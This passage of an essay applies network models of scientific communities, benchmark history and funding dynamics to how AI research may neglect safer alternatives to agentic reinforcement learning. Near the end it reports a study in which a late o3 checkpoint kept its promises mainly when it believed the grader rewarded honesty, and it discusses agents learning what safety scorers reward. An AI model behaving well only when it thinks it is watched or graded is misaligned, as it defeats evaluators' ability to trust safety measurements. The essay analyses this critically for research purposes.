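The update is simple in the version that *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner, 2016) examines. The established method succeeds half the time, and the new one succeeds with probability $0.5+\varphi$ or $0.5-\varphi$. Seeing $s$ successes in $n$ trials of the new method multiplies the odds that it is the better one by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varphi}{0.5-\varphi}\right)^{2s-n}$$

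With $\varphi = 0.1$ and four successes in ten trials, the odds in favour of the new method fall to four-ninths of their previous value. A scientist who was 66 per cent confident in the new method is now 46 per cent confident and goes back to the old one. Anyone who was more than about 69 per cent confident keeps using the new method.

Results from the old method contain no information about the new one. Once every scientist has gone back to the old method, they produce no more evidence about the new one, so they never have a reason to return to it.

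Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers, who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The treatment is better, but both get a mildly disappointing result. After all four share their results, their beliefs are 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the treatment again. Each of the two researchers had a 0.4 chance of getting such a result, so the chance of abandoning the better treatment this way is 0.16. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have tried the treatment again.

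In the model, the community can permanently abandon a better new method, but it can't permanently settle on a worse new one, because using that method keeps producing evidence against it. If the model applies to AI, the methods at risk of being wrongly abandoned are the ones that few people have tried.

Zollman simulated three networks of scientists 10,000 times each. In a ring, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a ring in which everyone also sees one particular member's results, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's. Scientists in the ring found the better method most often and those in the complete network least often, though they were much faster when they succeeded. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six scientists. Among those with six, the fraction of possible links in use predicted success better than any other common measure.

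In a sparse network, an unlucky result reaches fewer scientists. When only one scientist was still using the new method, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in a complete network of six as in the most reliable sparse one.

Bala and Goyal had found a related effect in an infinitely long line of people who each see only their immediate neighbours. These people always find the better option. If everyone also watches a small "royal family", they can miss it, because unlucky results in that family mislead everybody at once. A leading AI company whose results the whole field reads could mislead the field in the same way.

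In Kitcher's model, it takes a prize to persuade some researchers to work on a method they think is worse. Zollman's scientists all work on the method they think is best, and sparse communication keeps their opinions different for long enough to test both methods.

### The ulcer case

Zollman later offered the history of peptic ulcers as a real example. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported examining 1,180 people and finding no bacteria in the lining of their stomachs, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. On the usual account, this large and respected study persuaded doctors to drop the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. They concentrated on stomach acid for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

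Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether doctors took bacteria seriously before Palmer's study. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Palmer's study can't have ended much research on bacteria, at least in the English-language journals, because there was so little to end.

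Radomski and colleagues suggest other reasons for the decline. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. In the 1940s surgeons began cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion, and the operation seemed to work. Many doctors also came to blame stress, especially when ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

They also question the mechanism, because the more widely a mistake circulates, the more people might notice it. Palmer, for example, cited a paper in which two researchers had already warned about the staining method. The scientists in Zollman's model take every result at face value, so extra readers can't catch errors. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a real community that dropped the better theory mainly because misleading results had spread.

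The corrected history may be a better guide to AI than the original. The operation worked, so doctors had less reason to look for another cause, and the bacterial theory could fade without anyone refuting it. Agentic RL has likewise produced large gains since 2024, and no famous failed experiment has discredited Scientist AI or the other safer candidates.

### When fewer links help

Zollman's result also depends on how hard the two methods are to tell apart. In the original simulations, the new method succeeded 50.1 per cent of the time, and each scientist ran 1,000 trials a round. A batch of that size misleads, by giving fewer than 500 successes, about 46 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance. If the new method's success rate is 53 per cent, a batch misleads less than 3 per cent of the time.

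Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many settings. With six scientists, the ring was about two percentage points more reliable when the new method succeeded 51 per cent of the time, but its advantage was effectively zero from 53 per cent upwards. Larger communities also gained less from sparse links, because so many people were producing evidence. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, scientists in the complete network found the better method in 99.12 per cent of runs and those in the ring found it in every run, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network.

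Sparse links helped most when the methods were similar, the community was small and each batch of evidence was small. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues advise against reducing communication. A community short of evidence has the most to lose by discarding some. It would do better to run more trials or have some members test the method that looks worse. They also point out that nobody can know beforehand how similar two methods will be.

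Some questions in AI research are on the easy side of this line. When OpenAI's o1 far outscored GPT-4o on a mathematics examination, researchers were unlikely to be misled about which model was better at such problems, however much they communicated. It is much harder to tell whether a safer paradigm could match agents. A fair trial might take years and a great deal of computing power, and only a few organisations could run one, so the community that could produce evidence on this question is small even though the field has a very large number of researchers.

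Some disagreement still helps in most versions of these models, even though sparse communication is a poor way to preserve it. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares sparse communication with community size, firm initial beliefs, adaptive learning methods and weak ties between groups, and concludes that it is only one of several ways to avoid settling too early. Scientists with firm initial beliefs, for example, keep testing a method after a few bad results. But firm beliefs and sparse communication together can preserve disagreement long after the evidence should have ended it.

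### Letting others explore

Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016) challenges the common view that science works best when institutions leave scientists alone. It changes the rule that scientists always use the method they think best. Each simulated scientist calculates which method has produced better results on average so far, uses it with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and tries the other with probability $\varepsilon$.

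With eight scientists, the ring did better than the complete network when $\varepsilon$ was small, as in Zollman's earlier work, but worse when $\varepsilon$ was larger. If people keep trying both methods whatever they read, they keep producing evidence about both, and sharing it helps everyone. Rosenstock and colleagues reproduced both effects using values of 0.05 and 0.35 for $\varepsilon$, and found that both shrank when it was more obvious which method was better. On this evidence, open communication is most dangerous when everybody also uses whichever method currently looks better.

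Laboratories have little incentive to explore when they can learn from each other's results. Suppose that testing a neglected method sets a laboratory back 10 units of progress on its main work, and that the resulting knowledge is worth 1 unit to each of 50 laboratories. The test is worth 50 units to the field, but the laboratory that runs it has a net loss of 9, so every laboratory would rather have another one run it. Wu and O'Connor report that Kummerfeld and Zollman take this free-rider problem as a reason for funders to support exploration.

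Credit can compensate a laboratory for testing a neglected method if the method succeeds, because the laboratory then wins Kitcher's prize. A careful negative result usually brings much less credit, although it may save 49 other laboratories from repeating the work. The problem is worse for safer AI, because a company that tested an alternative and published the result would help competitors that had spent the same months improving their agents.

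A company could avoid this by keeping the result to itself. In the example, secrecy doesn't make the test worthwhile, because the laboratory still spends 10 units to gain 1. Secrecy would help only if exclusive knowledge were worth much more than shared knowledge, perhaps because it led to a better product.

### Landscapes with more than one peak

Bandit models treat methods as separate options, although AI paradigms share parts. Landscape models account for this overlap by placing every possible research approach near similar ones and giving it a height that represents how good it is. Researchers search for high points without knowing the landscape in advance.

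In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon published a model of scientists searching a landscape with two smooth hills. "Followers" built on approaches that others had already tried, while "mavericks" avoided them. The mavericks made much more progress, and adding a few to a community of followers also helped the followers. In 2015 J. McKenzie Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson identified errors behind these conclusions. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown that a community benefits from mixing strategies. The mavericks' success is therefore weak evidence for supporting unusual AI research just because it is unusual.

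More recent work often uses NK landscapes, which come from theoretical biology. An approach consists of $N$ yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on $K$ of the others:

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi_i\bigl(d_i; S(d_i)\bigr)$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$th choice, $S(d_i)$ is the set of $K$ choices that affect its value, and $\phi_i$ is its contribution to the total. If $K$ is zero, a researcher can improve each choice separately and will reach the top. As $K$ grows, the landscape has more peaks, and the researcher can get stuck on a low one.

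Suppose a laboratory's current approach scores 0.6. Changing only the training data lowers the score to 0.4, and changing only the training objective lowers it to 0.5, but changing both raises it to 0.8. A laboratory that makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements will never find the better approach. Scientist AI proposes changing both the data and the training signal, so a poor test result for one component might reveal little about the whole design.

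*Better than Best* (Wu, 2023) compares two communities of 100 members on an NK landscape with 20 choices, which gives more than a million possible approaches. Members spent some rounds changing one choice at a time and other rounds copying a neighbour. In one community everyone copied their best-performing neighbour, while in the other everyone copied a random neighbour who was doing better than they were.

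The community that copied the best improved faster at first, but the second community usually finished higher because its members spread over several decent approaches and explored around each. This happened in every combination of settings where members did not copy every round. More links sharply lowered the first community's final score, while the second remained accurate. Members of the second community never have to accept a worse approach, as a maverick does, so this way of preserving variety demands less of them.

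Some researchers can free-ride again when the two kinds mix. In Wu's mixed community, everyone eventually reached the same approach, but those who copied the best did better along the way. They benefited from the variety the others maintained but didn't add to it themselves. An AI company that always adopts the leading method benefits similarly from companies that spend longer on the second or third best.

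### Results, verdicts and secrets

Wu also modelled a community in which one group reads the others' results but keeps its own private, much as companies can read academic papers without publishing their own results. Wu and O'Connor report that if the secretive group is small, it reaches true beliefs more often. Everyone else has less evidence, so they spend longer testing options that will turn out to be worse, and the secretive group learns from their tests. The secrecy creates transient diversity that benefits only the secretive group.

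Zollman's scientists share data without sharing opinions, and they draw no conclusion from a colleague's choice of method. Real researchers do both. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, separate the two kinds of message. Each of their simulated agents holds several rival theories. For each theory it has a set of estimates, which are what it would expect to observe if the theory were true, and a level of support $a_k$. Its probability for theory $k$ is

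$$q_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

After every observation, $a_k$ changes by the logarithm of the probability that theory $k$ had given to that observation, so a theory that predicted it well gains relative to the others. Agents can share their estimates, their support or both.

Hallgren and colleagues tested this with the phlogiston and oxygen theories of burning. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning solid loses mass, and the oxygen theory that it gains mass. In one experiment, the oxygen theory was right. Eight agents observed only how much gas the solid absorbed, and another eight observed only its change in mass. When the groups shared only estimates, the gas observers favoured phlogiston and the mass observers favoured oxygen. When they also shared support, both groups favoured oxygen.

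In another experiment, the evidence switched from favoring phlogiston to favoring oxygen after 80 rounds, and only 4 of the 24 agents could see the change clearly. The other 20 became nearly certain of the oxygen theory when the agents shared support, but not within the remaining 520 rounds when they didn't. Sharing only estimates slightly improved their predictions but made them change their minds even more slowly.

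These experiments are reassuring about sharing verdicts partly because the better-informed agents were right. A confident mistake would presumably spread the same way. Hallgren and colleagues also note that their agents don't choose their own experiments and that both theories always remain available, so the simulation can't test whether it is worthwhile to keep working on an unpopular theory. Still, the distinction between verdicts and evidence matters in AI, where few people can see the relevant evidence. OpenAI and Apollo Research could test successive stages of the o3 training run because OpenAI had the checkpoints. Most other researchers must rely on insiders' judgement about what the results mean for agentic RL as a whole.

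AI researchers often post preprints, which the whole field can read the same day. This brings the community close to Zollman's complete network, in which everyone sees everyone else's results. Company secrecy removes some of these links, but companies don't choose at random what to hide and what to announce. OpenAI announced o1's scores but not the details of its training method, so competitors knew that RL could produce such gains before they knew how.

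A community that announces its successes and hides its failures differs from both Zollman's and Wu's. Announcements draw competitors towards whatever worked. Hidden failures may keep some outsiders working on a method that insiders have dropped, which preserves variety but wastes effort repeating the same mistakes. If a company dropped a safer alternative after a short or badly designed test, nobody outside could check whether it had given up too soon.

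Zollman's model fits the history of AI only in part. The field's turn away from agents after 2016 looks like a community abandoning an option after poor early results, but progress on language models later revived interest in agents, which can't happen in the model. Today's safer approaches have been tested too little for a run of bad luck to explain their neglect. Most researchers seem to have thought them less likely to succeed than agentic RL before anyone had tried them at scale. Scientists in Zollman's model also ignore a method if none of them initially thinks it is better than the alternative.

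### Researchers that share one judgement

Starting beliefs matter more when AI systems do the research, because copies of a model can share the same one. Zollman's simulations draw each scientist's initial belief at random between 0 and 1, so each scientist has an even chance of trying the new method. The chance that none of ten scientists tries it is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. If ten thousand copies of an AI model share one randomly drawn belief, the chance that none of them ever tries it is 0.5, the same as for a single scientist.

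Real AI agents vary more than this, because operators give them different instructions and their outputs are partly random, but the variation can still be small. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5 per cent of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Hallgren and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model which fits everything into one account could keep refining a theory without detecting that a rival explains the evidence better, though they did not test language models for this.

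Human researchers can also lose variety by consulting the same AI adviser. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated this with 100 scientists, each making 20 choices on an NK landscape. The AI could advise on ten of the choices. It told everyone who asked to copy those ten from whichever scientist was currently doing best, regardless of how they would fit with the asker's other ten.

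The AI's advice reduced the variety of approaches by 25 per cent on average. This did no harm when the two sets of choices were nearly independent and scientists asked for advice only occasionally, because the community was converging on something good. When the choices depended more on each other, the final results were at best about the same as without AI, and heavy use made them worse. Scientists who could explore only 5 of the 20 choices themselves kept a small benefit. Those who could explore 15 made faster progress early on, but often ended with worse results than an identical community without AI.

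Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. Recommending the choices of a random scientist from the top tenth helped only when the two sets of choices were nearly independent. Advice tailored to each scientist helped much more widely, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased variety. However, the tailored adviser could identify the best single change for every scientist, which requires detailed information about their circumstances. Building AI probably involves many interdependent choices, including data, training signals and hardware, so a uniform recommendation could be especially harmful there.

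Asaria and colleagues have built a working research community of about ten thousand AI agents, most of them in groups under a few hundred lead researchers. A human sets the budget and writes calls for proposals, and the lead researchers decide what to propose. To keep the community varied, its designers made some lead researchers mavericks, some followers and some sceptics who try to refute other groups' results. The designers also hold conferences at intervals, so that groups have time to test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead.

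The first call was only for better pretraining of language models and named no technique, but the work still converged on one idea, building a large model from a smaller trained one. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30 per cent less computing power, and the groups that tested the claim did not all agree. The arrangement therefore left room for disagreement about a result, even though most of the community worked on the same approach. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the arrangement with unorganised agents using the same amount of computing power, so it isn't clear how much variety its institutions added.

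The AI judge that scored boldness gave the agents' proposals about 12 points less, out of 100, than the judges that scored method and value. Either the agents proposed few bold projects or that judge was too harsh.

Singer and Garzino Demo are more optimistic in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026). They argue that varied teams of AI agents would search more widely than one very capable system and would be less likely to settle too early. Their main historical example of settling too early is the usual ulcer story, which Radomski and colleagues' counts undermine, but their argument doesn't depend on that example. They also say that working in groups has fewer drawbacks for AI agents than for people.

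Using AI agents as researchers could make exploration easier. An operator with 10,000 agents could assign 500 of them to a safer paradigm even if every agent thought it unpromising, and the agents would have no careers to lose over a negative result. But the operator would still have to pay for their computing power, and would still have reason to hope that another company ran the test first.

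## How benchmarks decide what counts as progress

A person or AI that tests a neglected approach has to convince other researchers that the result matters. In AI research, this is usually done with a benchmark, which combines a task, a fixed set of test examples and a rule for scoring the answers. A speech recognition benchmark, for instance, might use recordings that no contestant has heard and score each program by the percentage of words it transcribes correctly. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds to this definition that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark as its shared way of comparing models.

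Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call this formal evaluation and contrast it with the "organic" evaluation that most sciences use for basic research. In organic evaluation, a few reviewers decide whether to publish a paper, and other researchers then spend years building on it or ignoring it. They weigh several values at once, such as accuracy, simplicity, cost and how much a result explains, without fixed weights. The process is slow, and outsiders often can't tell whether the field is making progress. A benchmark gives a quick result that anyone can read, but it covers only the values included in its score.

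### From rival schools to measured tasks

Koch and Peterson trace AI's reliance on benchmarks to a failure of organic evaluation. From the 1950s to the 1980s the field had several rival schools. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving, John McCarthy wanted machines to reason by formal logic, Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple modules working together, and Frank Rosenblatt built networks loosely modelled on neurons. The field had the variety that Kitcher wanted but no good way to learn from it, because the schools disagreed about what would count as success and their computers were too weak to test the ideas on much more than puzzles.

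The field's main funder, the US military research agency DARPA, asked for little evidence. According to a history DARPA commissioned, programme managers lacked the expertise to assess the work and judged it partly by how nervous the speakers looked. Much of the money disappeared in the late 1980s, after companies had promised far too much for expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from hand-written rules.

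In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Whoever scored highest on unseen data would win the grant, and all contestants had to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants, and a statistical program from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively.

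Benchmarks can help an unpopular method. An outsider's high score is hard to ignore, whereas peer review may depend on people who built their careers on a rival approach. A shared test also makes it easier to tell which of two methods is better. In simulations by Rosenstock and colleagues, communities rarely abandoned the better method when the difference was easy to see.

### One winner after 2012

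For the next 25 years the field used benchmarks and pursued a variety of methods. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all scored reasonably well, and several of them were popular for a few years. Reviewers still cared about values other than benchmark scores. Many papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reaches 85 per cent accuracy with a thousand examples and 88 per cent with a million, while another reaches 60 per cent and then 95. The curve shows that the first method is much better when data are scarce. Koch and Peterson say that tables of final scores have largely replaced such curves, and a table would rank the second method higher.

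In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its competitors'. Its design was nearly the same as a 1989 network's, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000, and its developers trained it on graphics chips. After that, larger networks trained on more data kept scoring higher. Other methods could not use the chips or the data as well.

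Koch and Peterson base their account on archives, 45 interviews with people from universities, companies and government, and 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for keywords associated with five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, multiplied from 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of a fast-growing field.

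A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforce each other. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which large networks are best at, and large networks are so opaque that they are difficult to judge by anything else. If this is right, the concentration will be harder to reverse than the fashions of the 1990s were.

The publication counts can't establish that benchmarks caused the concentration. The counts would look the same if researchers had recognised the best method on their own, and technology companies' growing budgets also encouraged concentration. The years before 2012 suggest that benchmarks alone don't make a field concentrate. Benchmarks make it obvious which method is ahead, so researchers converge on one approach once it has a large and lasting lead.

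Koch and Peterson concede that the concentrated field progressed faster. They think AI's most dramatic advances came largely because the field gave up setting its own agenda and accepted narrow, measured goals. They say that perhaps the best argument for the resulting "monoculture" is that it has brought the field closer to its original aim of general AI. They think it is impossible to answer whether such a field is better or worse at producing knowledge overall.

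### From a score to a reward

A benchmark with an automatic score is already most of what a developer needs for RL. A model's expected score on $n$ problems is

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)}\left[s(x_i, y)\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is a problem, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_i)$ gives the probability of each answer from a model with parameters $\theta$, and $s$ is the scoring rule. If the developer uses $s$ as the reward, single-step RL maximises this same quantity. Only the problems should differ, since training on the test would make the score meaningless. For an agentic task, $y$ is a sequence of actions.

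Training for the older benchmarks took more human work. ImageNet's contestants trained their models on 1.3 million images that people had labelled. Reinforcement learning needs only a rule that marks answers right or wrong, which *The State Of LLMs 2025* calls a "verifiable" reward.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had lost trust in benchmarks because they are "almost by construction verifiable environments" and therefore immediately open to this kind of training. By his account, laboratories build training environments that closely resemble the popular tests, and scores rise without a matching gain in general ability.

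The claim that the field turned to RL partly because it had organised itself around benchmarks is a further inference. Koch and Peterson's history ends in 2021, and Karpathy describes what benchmarks make possible, not why companies chose RL. There is also evidence against a strong version of the claim. Atari games had scores in 2013, but RL agents for general computer use still failed a few years later because no model was good enough to earn the first reward. Pretraining later made models good enough. The field's use of benchmarks may better explain which abilities improved first once RL worked, since mathematics and programming already had many tasks that a program could mark.

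Judging progress by benchmarks also suits some safer approaches poorly. A public ranking of forecasts about future events would be a natural benchmark for Scientist AI, but using it to choose between versions of the Predictor would break LawZero's rule of consequence-invariance. LawZero could still compare versions using questions about a fixed set of past data.

### Advantages that nobody scores

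A safer paradigm could win over the field as BBN did, by scoring higher. This is difficult when its main advantage is something the popular benchmarks don't measure. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that a newcomer must then introduce a new idea and at the same time match the test scores of an established method that others have spent years tuning for those tests. Its example is machine translation, for which researchers tried neural networks in 1997, but statistical systems dominated until around 2014.

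The term "exaptation", borrowed from biology, describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later becomes important for another. For example, some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became bones of the middle ear. Ideas can be reused in the same way, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. A version of the algorithm that now trains neural networks first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, and no benchmark written by someone looking for a way to train networks could have led to it.

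All these examples are of ideas that survived, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can list the good ideas that benchmarks led researchers to abandon. They reply that conservationists can't say which lost species would have proved essential either, and still have good reason to protect biodiversity. That comparison supports keeping some variety, but it doesn't establish how much. The translation example is also weaker than it looks, because neural networks needed computing power and data that didn't exist in 1997, so for much of that period the benchmarks may have correctly identified which method worked. Lotfi and colleagues also cite Zollman's finding that less connected communities are more often right, which holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

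Their more important argument is that scoring safety differs from scoring capability. Whether a system is fair, interpretable or aligned with human values depends on standards that people have to work out together and haven't agreed on, whereas whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. Some reasonable definitions of fairness can't hold at the same time. A benchmark could therefore quickly lead the field towards whichever definition someone wrote down first.

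This applies more to fairness than to the main worry about agentic RL. Whether a model will break a promise when its grader rewards doing so is a factual question about the model. People with very different values could agree on the answer, but it is hard to find. For hidden aims, better experiments may therefore help more than further debate about definitions.

Adding more benchmarks may not help either. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, counted 231 benchmarks that 11 companies highlighted across 139 model releases in 2025. Only one company used each of 63.2 per cent of these benchmarks, which makes models from different companies hard to compare. Many benchmarks that supposedly measured broad knowledge or reasoning mostly tested science and mathematics. The releases listed in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026)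 that assessed social bias all used the same benchmark, either alone or with one other.

Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to run several rankings side by side. Suppose reviewers give one paper 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for performance, and give another 7 for both. The second has the higher average, 7 to 6, but a conference that also accepted the top papers for novelty would publish both. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken - Don't Let AI Be Its Own Judge* recommends nearly the opposite, a single benchmarking framework with live tests and strict quality control. That would make cheating harder and comparisons easier, but it would also give the framework's designers great influence over what counts as progress.

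### Putting a score on safety

The obvious fix is to score safety too, so that an approach can earn credit for it. Researchers have produced many safety benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identified 40 for agents alone, published between April 2023 and March 2026.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measure anything different from capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and gave each model an overall capability score:

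$$c_i = \sum_{j} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s score on test $j$, adjusted so that every test has the same average and spread, and the weights $w_j$ are chosen to separate the models most. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always separate the models more. They then ranked the models by $c_i$ and by each safety benchmark, and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

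Two popular measures of alignment largely measure capability. Scores on MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 conversational questions, had a correlation of 0.79 with overall capability scores and 0.80 with the computing power used in training. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, both correlations were about 0.62. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Comparing the figures this way slightly exaggerates the overlap between alignment and capability, because an overall score tends to correlate more strongly with each test than the tests do with one another. Still, a company could raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

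Benchmarks of this kind would hurt a safer paradigm that is behind on capability, because its lower capability would reduce its scores on both the capability tests and the tests meant to show its safety advantage.

Other safety measures are more distinct from capability. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no general correlation between a model's size and its resistance to attacks meant to make it misbehave, and in several model families the larger models resisted less well. *DeepSight* (2026) found that scores for resistance to manipulation fell from 30–33 per cent for models from 2024 and early 2025 to generally 1–5 per cent for those from later in 2025, with a partial recovery that December. On a measure that can fall while capabilities rise, a safer approach can at least show an advantage.

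Spelda and Stritecky (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science*, propose a related test, which a new benchmark of any kind passes if models' scores on it are hard to predict from their scores on existing benchmarks. The test is a useful filter, but a benchmark that gave models random scores would also pass. As Ren and colleagues say, a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good.

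Most existing safety benchmarks test for known problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 covered only predefined, known risks, while two tested for wholly unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 stated which risks they left out. In 166, the main or only measure was a pass rate, which counts a rude reply and a dangerous one as equal failures unless the benchmark also grades severity, as only 36 did.

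A pass rate also leaves out how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse harmful requests by how common those requests are. One model had similar refusal rates in two categories, 97.8 per cent for self-harm and 95.1 per cent for hate and toxicity. But hate and toxicity requests are nearly three times as common, so an estimated 1 in about 15,000 queries is a request of that kind that the model fails to refuse, compared with 1 in 90,000 for self-harm.

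Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. The developers said it is hard to get human raters to agree about what is safe, and hard to know whether a result will hold once people are using the system. Five interviews can't represent the whole field, but Lotfi and colleagues would predict the difficulty of getting raters to agree.

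### When looking safe is enough

A more serious objection is that a safety score rewards whatever looks safe to the scorer. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got perfect scores because a separate filter blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the model. The filter may protect users well, but the scores don't measure how the models themselves respond to harmful prompts. Averages can also hide inconsistency. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a model that declines to answer on one run and answers on the next can have the same accuracy as a consistent one.

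The objection gets stronger once developers train on the score. They can use an automatic safety score as an RL reward just as easily as a mathematics score. Suppose a safer paradigm passes 99 per cent of a benchmark's tests and an agent passes 90 per cent. The agent's developer then trains it on similar tests until it also passes 99 per cent. The safer paradigm has lost its measured advantage, but the score doesn't show whether the agent became safer or learned to recognise what the scorer rewards. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues studied, for example, usually kept its promise only when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A benchmark that tested only that condition would have made it look much more honest than the early checkpoint.

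Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to check that a safety metric tracks the real goal before it is used to decide which work survives. They don't conclude that people should stop measuring safety. The o3 experiment, which varied what the model believed about its grader, suggests one way to do this check. Such a test is much harder to run than a fixed list of questions because it involves training the model further. Developers could also spoil the test by training on it, so somebody would have to keep it out of their training data.

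## How company money and past investment favour one approach

Companies pay for nearly all the largest AI experiments, and they have already spent a great deal on agents. Their money could keep the field on agentic RL even if every researcher judged the evidence honestly, because researchers also need funding for safety tests that developers can't train on and for serious trials of neglected ways of building AI.

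### How funders can shift a field without corrupting anyone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how company funding can mislead a whole field without changing anybody's mind, whereas the usual worry is that it tempts scientists to bend their results. The paper's example comes from heart medicine. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, comes before most heart attacks, so in the late 1970s drugs that suppressed arrhythmias seemed likely to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed the idea cautiously. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the arrhythmias stopped, which takes days or weeks to measure instead of years.

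Drug companies funded the people who used the quick measure. When manufacturers held a conference on how the US regulator should assess the drugs, they chose Morganroth to chair it. One speaker there called counting cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with company money published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on advisory panels. Eventually researchers without company money used the quick measure too. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had probably killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

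Morganroth had recommended the same methods before taking any company money. The companies could pick researchers whose opinions already suited them, so they did not need to change anyone's opinion.

Holman and Bruner test this explanation by adding to Zollman's bandit model. Twenty scientists choose between giving no treatment, which succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and giving a drug, which succeeds 45 per cent of the time. They measure success differently, so the drug might seem to work 49 per cent of the time by one scientist's measure and 41 per cent by another's. They also differ in how many trials they run. Now and then a scientist leaves, and a newcomer learns the measure of some existing scientist $k$, with probability

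$$\frac{E_k}{\sum_n E_n}$$

where $E_k$ is the number of trials that scientist $k$ runs in each round. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose measure puts the drug's success rate above 48 per cent.

In a simplified version of the model, all twenty scientists run 75 trials a round, and five of them use a measure that makes the drug look better than it is. Without company money, that measure has a 25 per cent chance of eventually spreading to the whole community. If the company pays for 20 more trials a round for each scientist who uses the measure, the chance rises to about 68 per cent. With 100 more trials, it is about 98 per cent. In Holman and Bruner's own simulations, even modest funding made the community clearly less likely to settle on the better option.

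Variety does harm in this model, although it helps in Kitcher's and Zollman's, where scientists benefit from trying different options. Holman and Bruner's scientists differ in how they measure the options, and some of their measures rank the worse of the two higher. This makes the community less accurate even without a company. It also lets a company choose which measures to support, so its money would have no effect if everyone measured success in the same way.

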